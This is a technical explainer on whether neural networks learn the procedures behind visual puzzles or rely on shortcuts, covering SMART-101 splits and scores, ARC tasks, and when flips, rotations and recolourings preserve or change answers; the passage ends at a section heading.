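# Do neural networks learn the procedure behind visual puzzles? Shortcuts, generalization and the choice of data augmentation

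## Visual puzzles, solving procedures and shortcuts

A visual puzzle is a question about a picture that a person can answer by looking and reasoning, with little or no outside knowledge. Machine-learning researchers use such puzzles to study how neural networks reach their answers, because the correct answer follows from the picture and a rule, and a program can check it. One puzzle, from a mathematics competition for schoolchildren, shows flowers scattered around a rectangle and a triangle. A bee visits every flower that is inside the rectangle but outside the triangle, and the child has to count the flowers it visits. The options are 9, 10, 13, 17 and 20, and the answer is 9. Cherian, Peng and colleagues made this one of the 101 puzzle types in their SMART-101 dataset (*Are Deep Neural Networks SMARTer than Second Graders?*, 2022).

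A careful child would do something like this:

1. Find the outline of the rectangle and the outline of the triangle.
2. Find every flower on the page.
3. Drop each flower that is not inside the rectangle.
4. Of those that remain, drop each flower that is inside the triangle.
5. Count what is left and pick the option with that number.

These steps work for any version of the puzzle, whatever its layout, colours or numbers. A sequence of steps that works for every version is a procedure, or algorithm. Cherian and colleagues call the puzzle type a root puzzle, and each picture with its question and answer an instance. The same procedure solves every instance of a root puzzle.

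A network trained on many instances of the flower puzzle can also arrive at 9 without checking any flower's position. It may have stored a picture with nearly the same layout and repeat that picture's answer. If 9 is the most frequent answer to this puzzle in the training data, it may give 9 for that reason. Or it may estimate the count from how crowded the page is. When a program scatters flowers evenly, a page with more flowers usually has more of them inside the rectangle too, so overall density is a fair guide to the count. On a familiar picture, all three methods give the same answer as the child's five steps.

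The most frequent answer alone is worth something. On their counting puzzles, Cherian and colleagues found that always giving a root puzzle's commonest training answer produced the exact number in 21.7 percent of test cases, against 9.4 percent for an answer picked at random. Multiple-choice scoring can blur things further. Their scoring picks the option closest to the number a model produces, so a model that counts 8 flowers for the bee gets credit for choosing 9. (They report exact answers separately for this reason.)

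### Why familiar examples cannot settle the matter

A shortcut is a cue or memorised pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the link between cue and answer breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape, size and position all predicted the answer in the training data, so the network could not have determined from that data which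 one it was meant to use.

The design of the network also affects which shortcuts it can use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over the picture. They also concede that which rule counts as the intended one is partly a matter of judgment. This is less of a problem for the flower puzzle, since its question gives the rule explicitly.

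The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses instances, answers or puzzle types that the researchers kept out of training. What the test can detect depends on what they held out. Testing on new flower pictures from the same program will expose a network that only memorized the old ones, but not one that estimates the count from density, because crowded pages have higher counts in the new pictures too. Holding out an answer, so that no training picture has the answer 9, for example, makes a harder test, and holding out a whole root puzzle makes an even harder one.

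Researchers test two kinds of network on visual puzzles. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It is trained on a very large body of material before it is tested, and outsiders often cannot tell which puzzles that material included. A small solver trained from scratch learns only from the puzzles its developers give it, and there are seldom enough of them. Developers therefore use data augmentation, making extra training examples by altering existing ones. Geometric augmentation flips, rotates, crops or shifts the picture. Instance generation instead uses a program that follows the puzzle's rule to create entirely new examples and compute their correct answers.

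### The ARC format

Much of the work on small solvers uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each ARC task consists of a few demonstration pairs of input and output grids, plus a test input. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then use it to construct the output for the test input. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours.

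The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, includes an example with 2 by 2 grids. The files store colours as numbers. Here 0 is the background, and a slash separates the upper row from the lower one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pair | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration pair | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration pair | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
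| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 8 / 8 8 (the solver has to produce this) |

The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, but other rules also fit the demonstrations. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so "fill the grid with the colour from the left column" reproduces every demonstration but fails on the test grid, where the left column is empty. "Fill the grid with the largest number" gets the test right as well. It would fail only on a grid such as a single 1 among 9s, which is an equally good instance of the puzzle because the numbers are assigned to colours arbitrarily. A correct ARC output shows that the solver found a rule that fits one more grid. That is strong evidence that it found the intended rule in a complicated task, but weak evidence in a task this simple.

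The solver chooses the size of the output grid and fills in every cell, and one wrong cell fails the task. Chollet originally allowed three trials per test input. He and his colleagues presented a harder set of tasks in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. A solver gets two trials under the success criterion in ARC Prize's repository for the newer tasks, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. Researchers use pass@k for the share of tasks for which at least one of k submitted answers is correct, so a score with two trials is pass@2. People averaged 66 percent on the public evaluation tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the competition, at least two untrained members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

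AI systems now score higher than that average. In results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, four teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the best reached 91.25 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03 percent. A network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard.

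These systems differ in whether they express a candidate procedure as code that a person can read. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does, and that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. It runs several agents on one language model. Each agent writes and tests programs that turn input grids into output grids, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. A small solver that goes straight from grid to grid produces no such code, so researchers have to infer what it is doing from its behaviour or internal activity.

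Chollet worried about shortcuts from the start. He avoided generating most of the ARC tasks with a single master program, because a solver could reverse-engineer the program and skip the reasoning. He still warned in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that ARC had only 1,000 tasks, with some conceptual overlap, and that this might leave it open to strategies that involve no intelligence.

### A working test

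A solver has learned the procedure to the extent that its answers stay correct when irrelevant details change and change correctly when relevant ones do. In the flower puzzle, petal colour and a flower far outside the rectangle are irrelevant. Moving a flower across an outline is relevant, and so is swapping "inside" for "outside" in the question.

Let a(x) be the right answer to puzzle x, s(x) the solver's answer, and g(x) the puzzle after an edit g. The test requires s(g(x)) = a(g(x)) both for edits that keep the right answer the same, where a(g(x)) = a(x), and for edits that change it. An answer is invariant under an edit if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes predictably to match the edit. For example, if every grid of an ARC task is rotated by 90 degrees, the correct output rotates by 90 degrees too.

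Take a training set in which 9 is the most frequent answer and crowded pages have higher counts. The ways of answering the flower puzzle then come apart like this:

| Way of answering | Familiar picture (right answer: 9) | Twenty more flowers outside the rectangle (right answer: 9) | One counted flower moved out of the rectangle (right answer: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Memorised layout | 9 | 9, or no match | 9 |
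| Most frequent answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Flower density | 9 | too high | 9 |

A network that always gives the most frequent answer, whatever the picture, will give the same answer after an irrelevant edit. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the procedure, and a study that makes only irrelevant edits can overestimate the network.

A network can learn the procedure to different degrees. It may count reliably up to ten but make mistakes at thirty. It may handle upright rectangles but not tilted ones, or follow the steps on clear pictures but give the most frequent answer when the page is crowded. A score of 60 percent is compatible with any of these. In principle, a network could also pass the test by memorising enough pictures, but forty flowers on a hundred possible spots allow about 10^28 layouts even if the shapes stay fixed, far more than any training set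 contains.

A wrong answer can come from misreading the picture rather than from taking a shortcut. A network that mistakes two overlapping flowers for one, then carries out every step correctly, will answer 8. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two causes. Misreadings should usually produce answers close to the correct number, while a density-based network's errors should grow as researchers add irrelevant flowers. Researchers can also give the model the same puzzle in words, so that it doesn't have to interpret a picture.

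### Five kinds of puzzle, and one broad verdict

The survey *Reasoning or Pattern Matching?* (Lymperaiou, Karampinis et al., January 2026) sorts visual puzzles by the main kind of reasoning they require. In inductive puzzles, such as ARC, the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In analogical puzzles, the solver finds a relation in one set of pictures and applies it to another. In algorithmic puzzles, the rules are given, and the solver applies them step by step while keeping track of the current state. Deductive puzzles, such as Sudoku, have constraints from which the answer follows. Geometric or spatial puzzles depend on properties such as position and rotation. These kinds overlap, and the flower puzzle is best described as algorithmic with a spatial check in the middle.

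Lymperaiou and colleagues mainly conclude that vision-language models' apparent competence on such puzzles comes mostly from pattern matching, not faithful inference. Some of their evidence is the kind the working test calls for. Accuracy drops sharply when researchers change visual details that are irrelevant to the answer, and rules that a model seems to have found often do not carry over to new renderings. The models also give fluent explanations that do not match the picture or the answer. Low scores alone are weaker evidence, and Lymperaiou and colleagues acknowledge that poor perception makes it hard to say why models fail. Their conclusion also rests on models from before 2026. ARC scores since then show how fast systems have improved, but they do not measure how well models solve puzzles when they have to look at a picture, because ARC tasks come as grids of numbers and Frieder's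 system tries to solve them by writing programs.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a network has the procedure:

- Theory works out which alterations keep a puzzle's answer and which change it. This can rule out an augmentation for a given puzzle, but cannot establish what any particular network has learned.
- Training with held-out instances, answers or root puzzles measures how far learning carries beyond the examples.
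- An ablation removes or changes one component of a system, for instance the flipped training copies, and measures how much of the score depended on it.
- Edited pictures apply the working test directly, provided that some of the edits change the right answer.
- Text versions of a puzzle help to separate misreading from faulty reasoning.
- Inspection of the rule a model states, or of its internal representations, can expose a right answer that came from a wrong rule. A model may still state one rule and use another.

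## When flipping, rotating or recolouring a picture changes the answer

The bee still visits nine flowers when the flower picture is mirrored from left to right. But mirroring a photograph of a cup to the left of a laptop changes the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" from yes to no. A developer who flips pictures to get more training examples has to know whether the answer changes, because a flipped copy with the wrong answer teaches the network something false.

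### Three effects on the answer

Let f(I, Q) be the right answer to question Q about picture I, and let T be a change to the picture, such as a flip or a crop.

The answer may be invariant under T, meaning that f(T(I), Q) = f(I, Q). For example, after a flip, a flower inside the rectangle is still inside it and a flower outside the triangle is still outside it, so the count is still nine. The developer can therefore copy the original answer.

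The answer may change in a way that can be worked out from the old answer. It is then equivariant, meaning that there is a matching change T′ for answers, with f(T(I), Q) = T′(f(I, Q)). If the question is which side of the laptop the cup is on, a mirror flip swaps "left" and "right", so a program can correct the answer without looking at the picture.

Sometimes the new answer can't be worked out from the old one. A crop may remove none of the nine flowers or several, so they have to be counted again. If the crop removes the cup, the question about its side has no answer. Rotation can also make the old answer useless. A quarter turn clockwise moves the bottom of the picture to the left, so the cup is now on the left if it used to be below the laptop, which can't be determined from the old answer, "left".

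The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) covers the two easy cases, in which applying an alteration g to a training pair (x, y) gives a new pair. The new pair is (g(x), y) if the label is invariant and (g(x), g̃(y)) if it is equivariant, where g̃ is the matching change to the label. According to the survey, flips and crops generally don't change the label of a photograph that a network only has to classify, as a mirrored cat is still a cat. Visual puzzles are harder because the effect depends on the question as well as the alteration.

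| Question | Left-right mirror flip | Quarter turn clockwise | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many flowers are inside the rectangle but outside the triangle? | Same answer | Same answer | Count again |
| Is the cup to the left or the right of the laptop? | Swap left and right | Check whether the cup was above or below | Same answer if both objects remain, otherwise no answer |
| At which pixel (x, y) is the cup? | x becomes width − x | x becomes height − y, and y becomes x | Subtract the position of the crop's top left corner, if the cup remains |

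Even a simple correction can go wrong when the questions and answers are sentences. In *SVQA-R1*, Wang and Ling (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite spatial questions and answers about photographs to suit mirrored copies. They note that a mirror flip exchanges left and right but preserves distances and relations such as "next to" and "in front of". GPT-4o tended to swap "left" and "right" mechanically, and many of the resulting pairs were contradictory. For example, if the original question is "Is the cup on the left?" and the answer is "yes", a correct rewrite can change "left" to "right" or change the answer to "no", but doing both produces a false label. Most pairs came out right once Wang and Ling told GPT-4o to check its rewrite against the flip.

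They used the pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. The model answered the question about each photograph and its mirror image eight times, and if it did better on one of the two, they reduced the reward for its good answers on that one in proportion to the gap. A model that gets one view right by luck therefore earns less reward. Their main result is a score of 58 percent on Q-Spatial++, but that test can't show whether the model learned left from right, because all 101 questions concern distances, which are the same in a mirror image.

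*SIGMA* (2026) illustrates the damage from flipping pictures without correcting the text. SIGMA is a system that marks which regions of a picture an editing instruction has changed. Its original training flipped the pictures from before and after the edit, along with the correct mask, but left the instruction alone. An instruction to recolour the lamp on the left could then come with a picture whose lamp was on the right. About 5.7 percent of the samples had wording of this kind, and training flipped half of all samples, so roughly 2.9 percent ended up mismatched. Retraining without those flips raised average agreement with masks drawn by people from 77.35 to 78.66 on one collection and from 72.05 to 72.62 on another (F1 scores, in percent). Gains this small could partly be due to chance, though 14 of the 16 edit categories improved. The damage would be much greater in a puzzle set made up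 entirely of left-or-right questions, where flipping half of the pictures without changing the text would make half of the labels wrong.

### Copies that add nothing

Cherian and colleagues needed far more pictures than their 101 root puzzles provided. They considered cropping and rotating the pictures they had, but had two objections. If a question asks about an object's orientation, flipping the picture can make the stored answer wrong. When the answer stays correct, the alteration may hardly change the puzzle. In their example, a circle looks the same after any rotation.

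The flower puzzle shows how little such copies can add. A square picture has eight symmetries: four rotations (including the one by zero degrees) and the mirror image of each. The eight versions of the flower picture all have the answer 9, and they all have the same total number of flowers, with the same sizes and gaps. A network that estimates the count from density is therefore trained on the same density and answer eight times, and the copies don't train it to check where each flower is.

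Eight new instances can have eight different answers. Cherian and colleagues' program for this puzzle picks two shapes and gives them random positions and sizes, sometimes adding other shapes as distractors. It places flower icons so that none crosses an outline. Then it chooses "inside" or "outside" for each shape, writes the matching question and computes the count. One sample instance asks for the flowers inside both a rectangle and a circle, with options from 1 to 6. Another asks for the flowers outside both a circle and a triangle, with options from 23 to 29. Flipping the original picture never changes the words "inside" and "outside", but a network that ignores those words will struggle with a training set of new instances like these.

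Flips can still break some shortcuts. In the star-and-moon example from Geirhos and colleagues, each shape appeared only in two diagonally opposite corners. A left-right flip moves the stars into the moons' corners, so a network also trained on flipped copies can't tell the shapes apart by position. Rotating the pictures by 180 degrees wouldn't break this shortcut, because it only swaps each shape's own two corners. The moons also stay smaller than the stars under every flip and rotation, so the network could still separate them by counting white pixels. An alteration can break a shortcut only if it changes the cue without also changing the answer to match.

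Cherian and colleagues wanted puzzle augmentations that make a model "algorithmically-equivariant" to the solutions. They use the phrase informally, but under the working test, a model is algorithmically equivariant if its answer stays right under every change that leads from one instance of a root puzzle to another. With ordinary equivariance, we can specify in advance how a change affects the answer, for example by swapping left and right. But if the program moves three flowers, enlarges the triangle and changes "inside" to "outside", no formula turns the old count into the new one, and only the procedure carries over. A person would have to count again, and a training set of flipped and rotated copies contains no examples of such changes.

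### In ARC, turning the grids turns the rule

ARC needs separate treatment because the answer is a grid and no question states the rule. Suppose the rule R turns each input grid x into the output R(x). If we apply the same alteration g, such as a quarter turn, to both grids, the new input is u = g(x) and the new output is g(R(x)). Since x = g⁻¹(u), where g⁻¹ undoes g, the new output is g(R(g⁻¹(u))). The altered pair is therefore an example of the rule gRg⁻¹, which undoes the alteration, applies the old rule, and then alters the result again.

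The new rule is the same as R only when gR = Rg, meaning that turning a grid and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then turning it. In that case, R and g commute. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same condition, f(gx) = g f(x), to define an equivariant function.

Take the rule "objects fall down" on a 3 by 3 grid, written like the earlier ARC example, with 5 for the object.

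| | Input | Output | The object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | Falls to the bottom |
| Both grids turned 90 degrees clockwise | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | Moves to the left edge |
| Both grids mirrored left to right | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 | Falls to the bottom |

The quarter turn produces a valid example of a different rule, "objects move left". The last two rows have the same input but different outputs, so no single rule fits both. Of the eight symmetries, only the left-right mirror and the rotation by zero degrees commute with falling. Of the other six, two make objects rise, two send them left and two send them right.

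Recolouring also commutes with some rules and not others. It commutes with falling as long as the background keeps its colour. A rule that names colours, such as "turn every 1 into a 2", commutes with all eight flips and rotations but not with most recolourings.

### Nearly three million variants of one task

*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of small recurrent solvers usually expand the ARC tasks. They apply one of the eight symmetries and one ordering of the nine non-background colours to each copy of a task. The colours can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a single task has 8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040 variants. Zhao and colleagues warn that these augmentations "may not preserve the underlying rules", as the falling example shows.

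Many of the variants look different but have the same rule. In the earlier ARC example, the solver fills a 2 by 2 grid with the colour of its one coloured cell. Only colours 1, 4, 6 and 8 occur there, and they can be replaced in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways. Together with the eight symmetries, that makes 24,192 variants that look different, but they all have the same rule because filling the grid commutes with every flip, rotation and recolouring. The variants of "objects fall down" have only four different rules, one for each direction, while those of "turn every 1 into a 2" have 72, one for each ordered pair of colours. In general, the number of different rules is 2,903,040 divided by the number of combined alterations that commute with the original rule.

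By a rough calculation, a variant adds little information to the original task. Picking one of the 2,903,040 variants takes log₂(2,903,040), or about 21.5 bits, while a cell that can have any of ten colours holds up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A solver that already has the original task therefore gets no more new information from a variant than from six or seven cells of a single grid. The complete set of variants adds hardly any more, because a program of a few lines can produce it from the original. Turning a task about falling objects into one about counting them would take a person's invention or a different generator.

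According to Zhao and colleagues, the usual recurrent solvers store a separate learned vector for every puzzle variant they train on. For ARC-AGI-1, that comes to about 876,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or 448 million parameters, while the networks that do the computing have 7 to 27 million. Zhao and colleagues call this table of vectors "inherently redundant" because a puzzle and its rotated copy have so much in common.

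Some developers build the symmetry into the network instead. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network in which flipping, rotating or recolouring the input does the same to the output. The justification is that an ARC puzzle is equally likely to appear in any orientation or colouring. The solver in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) has just the colour symmetry built in, so it trains on only eight copies of each puzzle, and it does about as well as an earlier solver that trained on a great many recolourings. Training on recolourings therefore seems mainly to teach a network that the names of the colours don't matter.

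### Why Land threw the extra pairs away

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a solver that scored 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks. Commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 propose candidate solutions by reasoning in text, looking at images and writing code. The solver tests the code on the task's demonstration pairs, but each task has only a few, so a wrong program can pass them all. Land hoped to get more test cases by recolouring, rotating or mirroring these pairs, but he discarded the idea for three reasons.

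- Recolouring adds little, because a program that overfits the original pairs will typically pass the recoloured ones too. "Fill the grid with the largest number", one of the wrong rules for the 2 by 2 task, is a case in point. As long as 0 remains the background, the one coloured cell always has the largest number. (Recolouring the background as well would expose this program, so Land's "typically" is needed.)
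- Rotating and mirroring change the meaning of some tasks. Land's examples are tasks with gravity, where "down" matters, and tasks such as map reconstruction, where the spatial relationships across the pairs encode the rule.
- A really informative new example has a new input and the correct output for it. Producing one requires the rule, which is what the solver is trying to find.

The third reason also explains why the solver can't just keep the harmless alterations. Another wrong program for the 2 by 2 task fills the grid with the colour from the left column. Mirroring a demonstration pair moves the coloured cell to the right column, where this program fails, so the mirrored pair correctly rules it out. In the falling task, a pair turned by 90 degrees would rule out the correct program. To tell these cases apart, the solver would need to know whether the rule commutes with the alteration,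 which requires already knowing the rule. A recoloured pair from "turn every 1 into a 2" would also rule out the correct program. Land's case rests on arguments like these, as he gives no score for the solver with the extra pairs.

### Why other solvers can use them

Many ARC solvers still flip, rotate and recolour grids on a large scale. This is valid because they alter the *whole* task, including the test input, and treat the result as a separate task. When the falling task is turned by 90 degrees, every object moves left, so the correct test output has its objects at the left edge. Turning this output back gives the answer to the original task. Land, by contrast, was going to add the altered pairs to the original task. With a turned pair added, the falling task would have some objects that fall and one that moves left, and the correct program would fail.

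Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) state the condition formally in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. Let p be a complete puzzle, with its demonstration pairs and test input, and let s be a candidate solution. An alteration φ is acceptable if P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p)), meaning the altered solution is as probable for the altered puzzle as the original solution is for the original puzzle. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) likewise applies each flip or rotation to all of a task's input and output grids.

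Solvers use these variants for answering as well as for training. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) give several altered versions of a task to a language model that reads the grids as text. They then reverse the alteration in each predicted grid and take a vote. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* gives the corresponding formula for numerical outputs, the average of g⁻¹f(gx) over the alterations g. If the vote covers all eight symmetries, rotating the original task only changes the order of the eight versions. Unless there is a tie, the winning grid therefore rotates with the task, even if the network's individual predictions do not.

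Small solvers also need a separate learned token for every variant of a puzzle, however wasteful the table of tokens may be. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a recurrent network that receives each grid together with a token for its puzzle. The solvers in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) follow the same protocol, with 1,000 augmented examples per puzzle. They don't receive the demonstration pairs when they answer the test input, so the token is the only link between the two. If the falling task and its quarter-turned copy shared a token, it would have to stand for both "down" and "left".

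Keeping the variants separate does have a drawback when the demonstrations don't fully determine the rule. Land describes an ARC-AGI-2 task in which the demonstrations show water flowing downward, and one of the test grids adds walls that block the flow. Everyday knowledge of water helps a person guess what should happen at a wall. Rotating the grids by 90 degrees and recolouring them makes the water look like something red flowing sideways. The correct output changes in the same way, but the hint is much harder to recognise. Franzen and colleagues' equation assumes that direction and colour carry no such hints, which is close to true for most ARC tasks but not all.

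### Choosing alterations in practice

The simplest policy is to turn off an alteration wherever it makes the labels wrong. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, did this when they adapted image-recognition networks to 19 tasks. They used random crops and left-right flips by default. They turned flips off for three tasks, in which the network had to report the orientation of a simple shape, its location, or the angle from which a camera saw a toy. They turned crops off for five tasks, including counting objects, judging distances and the same location task. They could easily have corrected the location label after a flip (x becomes width − x), but they dropped the flip instead.

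These networks needed only one decision per task, because each task posed a single fixed question, but a vision-language model gets a new question with every picture. *Self-Aug* (Im, Ali and Gupta, 2025) has the model read the question and choose whichever of six alterations to the picture should disrupt the answer most: a crop, a mask, noise, inverted colours or one of two kinds of flip. This happens while the model is answering and requires no training. The model scores each possible next word twice, once with the original picture (l) and once with the altered one (l′), and combines the scores as (1 + α)l − αl′. The subtraction penalises words that still score well after the alteration has spoilt the relevant evidence, since these are probably guesses. When asked whether an object was in the picture, the model chose the mask 87.6 percent of the time. It seldom chose the left-right flip,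 because few of the test questions were about left and right.

The benefit of choosing an alteration to suit each question is less clear than the main scores suggest. On a perception test called MME-P, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1278 with ordinary sampling, between 1303 and 1354 with one fixed alteration for all questions, and 1431 with Self-Aug. But Self-Aug also includes a new cut-off for unlikely words, and with an older cut-off it scored only 1345, no better than the best fixed alterations. Another result does support choosing by question, as the score was 1419 when the prompt explained what each alteration does and 1312 when it didn't.

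*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) explicitly defines label preservation relative to the question. A set of alterations t₁, …, t_M is label-preserving for picture x and question q if the true answer to (x, q) is also the true answer to (t_m(x), q) for every m. The same crop can therefore preserve the answer to one question but not to another. Zheng and Kurban used crops towards the part of the picture that the question concerns, masks over the background, slight changes of brightness or contrast, and small rotations. They placed the crops with a heuristic that needed little compute, so some crops may have cut off evidence that the model needed.

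As a control, Zheng and Kurban also made label-destroying crops, which are meant to remove the evidence for the answer. A model that takes its answer from the picture should keep giving that answer under the label-preserving alterations and stop giving it under the crops. They measured how much more often Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its answer under the label-preserving alterations than under the crops. The difference was 0.478 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, but only 0.025 on MATH-Vision, which consists of mathematical problems with pictures and is the closest of their four tests to the puzzles here. The small difference on MATH-Vision may mean that the model was ignoring the pictures, or that the crops failed to remove what mattered in the diagrams. The model also got only about a quarter of these problems right, so many of the answers it repeated were already wrong.

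Zheng and Kurban then tried using stability to pick the best of several answers. On TextVQA, this did no better than a majority vote when both methods added the same number of short, direct answers to the ones the model had reasoned out at length. The stability method got 86.2 percent correct, and the vote, whose short answers were about the *unaltered* picture, got 87.6 percent. A vote using only the long answers got 54.4 percent.

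## Training on some puzzles and testing on others

Cherian and colleagues built SMART-101 to test how well neural networks generalize from the puzzles they train on. In four experiments, they trained networks on some puzzles and tested them on others, holding out something different each time. The networks are several years old and far weaker than today's, but the same design can test newer models.

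### From 101 puzzles to 202,000

The 101 root puzzles come from Math Kangaroo, a yearly mathematics competition for schoolchildren. Cherian and colleagues took them from the American tests of 2012 to 2021 for first and second graders, who are typically six to eight years old. Each test has 24 questions in order of difficulty, and most of the root puzzles come from the first 16, which take up to three steps to solve. The puzzles fall into eight classes by the main skill they require: counting, arithmetic, logic, algebra, spatial reasoning, pattern finding, path tracing and measurement. Many need more than one skill. In one puzzle, several children share a pie, and each gets a piece with three cherries on it. To find the number of children, the solver counts the cherries and divides by three.

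Each root puzzle needed its own program, which took between 15 minutes and four days to write and generated 2,000 instances. The programs change the icons, positions, sizes and colours in the picture, and the numbers, sentence structure and some of the words in the question. As with the flower puzzle, the program computes the answer for each instance, and the solving procedure stays the same.

In one root puzzle, Jake jumps between circles along the lines that connect them. He can't visit any circle twice, and the child has to work out in how many ways he can get from circle S to circle F in exactly four jumps. The program makes a new instance like this:

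1. Pick a number of circles, N, which is at least four.
2. Pick a number of lines between N and N(N − 1)/2 (enough to connect every pair of circles), and place them at random.
3. Draw the circles and lines.
4. Pick a start and a finish at random.
5. List every route from start to finish that visits no circle twice, and count the jumps in each.
6. Pick one of these lengths for the question. The number of routes of that length is the answer.

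Suppose the program draws circles 0, 1, 2 and 3, with lines 0–1, 0–2, 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and Jake has to get from 0 to 3. There are four routes: 0-1-3, 0-2-3, 0-1-2-3 and 0-2-1-3. If the question asks for three jumps, the answer is 2. Removing the line between 1 and 2 changes the answer to 0. Adding a line between 0 and 3 leaves it at 2, because anyone who takes that line arrives after one jump. A solver that lists the routes gets all three versions right, but one that estimates the answer from the number of lines would wrongly raise its estimate when the new line is added.

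### Four things to hold out

The four experiments differ in how they split the data between training and testing.

| Split | What the network doesn't see in training | What a high score would rule out | What could still work without the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance split | 300 of the 2,000 instances of every root puzzle (it trains on 1,600, and 100 serve for validation) | Repeating the answer to a stored picture | A cue present in all of the program's pictures, such as the density of the flowers |
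| Answer split | Every instance that has the root puzzle's median answer | Choosing among answers from the training set | Estimating a number from a cue |
| Few-shot split | All but ten training instances of each of 21 root puzzles | Cues that take hundreds of examples to learn | Cues that show up in ten examples, such as the usual range of answers |
| Puzzle split | All instances of the 21 root puzzles (it trains on 77 others, and three serve for validation) | Anything learned from that puzzle alone | Cues shared with other puzzles |

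The 21 test puzzles are the ones for which Cherian and colleagues had children's results. They cover all eight skills, and the network trains on other puzzles for every skill before the test. The puzzle split comes closest to what the children faced, since they had not seen these puzzles before the competition.

### Two scores

The networks in this study do not receive the five options. "Solution accuracy" counts only answers that are exactly right, while "option accuracy" counts every answer that is closer to the correct option than to the other four.

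The second score allows larger errors when the options are further apart. In the bee puzzle, the two highest options are 17 and 20. If the right answer were 20, any estimate of 19 or more would count as correct, so a rough impression of how crowded the page is could be enough. In another instance, the options are 23, 24, 26, 27 and 29, so an estimate has to be almost exact.

The two scores also have different baselines. Guessing gives an option accuracy of 20 percent on every puzzle. Chance solution accuracy depends on the number of possible answers and averaged 8.4 percent in the instance split. Always giving the most common training answer for each root puzzle gave a solution accuracy of 17.3 percent. The children chose from the printed options, so their results are best compared with option accuracy.

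### What the networks scored

The network that did best on new instances combined ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with BERT, a language model that encodes the question. Each root puzzle had its own small image module, called an image head, and usually its own output head. All puzzles shared the rest of the network. In the few-shot and puzzle splits, they also shared one output head. The output head was either a classifier, which scores each possible answer and picks the highest-scoring one, or a regression head, which produces one number.

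| Test | Output head | Exact answer (%) | Right option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Classifier | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| New instances | Regression | 29.4 | 43.8 |
| Unseen answer | Classifier | 0.19 | 10.2 |
| Unseen answer | Regression | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| New puzzle after 10 examples | Classifier | 15.2 | 25.3 |
| New puzzle after 100 examples | Classifier | 24.4 | 33.4 |
| Wholly new puzzle | Classifier | 11.7 | 18.9 |
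| Wholly new puzzle | Regression | 8.2 | 19.7 |

Second graders averaged 77 percent on the 21 test puzzles.

On new instances, the network did far better than always choosing the most common answer would, so it had learned something from the pictures and questions. It solved more than 80 percent of the instances of about 25 root puzzles but almost none of the instances of several others, including most of those whose answer is a sequence of letters or numbers. Its option accuracy was lowest on path tracing, the class that includes Jake's puzzle. There it chose the right option 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the most common answer and 81.1 percent for second graders.

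Ten examples of a new puzzle helped less than the table suggests. The share of exact answers rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 17.7 percent on the same puzzles. The network may have learned little more from the ten examples than which answers were common. A hundred examples made a clearer difference, but the gains varied widely between puzzles. On one arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to nearly 70 percent.

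### Why some of the failures prove less than they seem to

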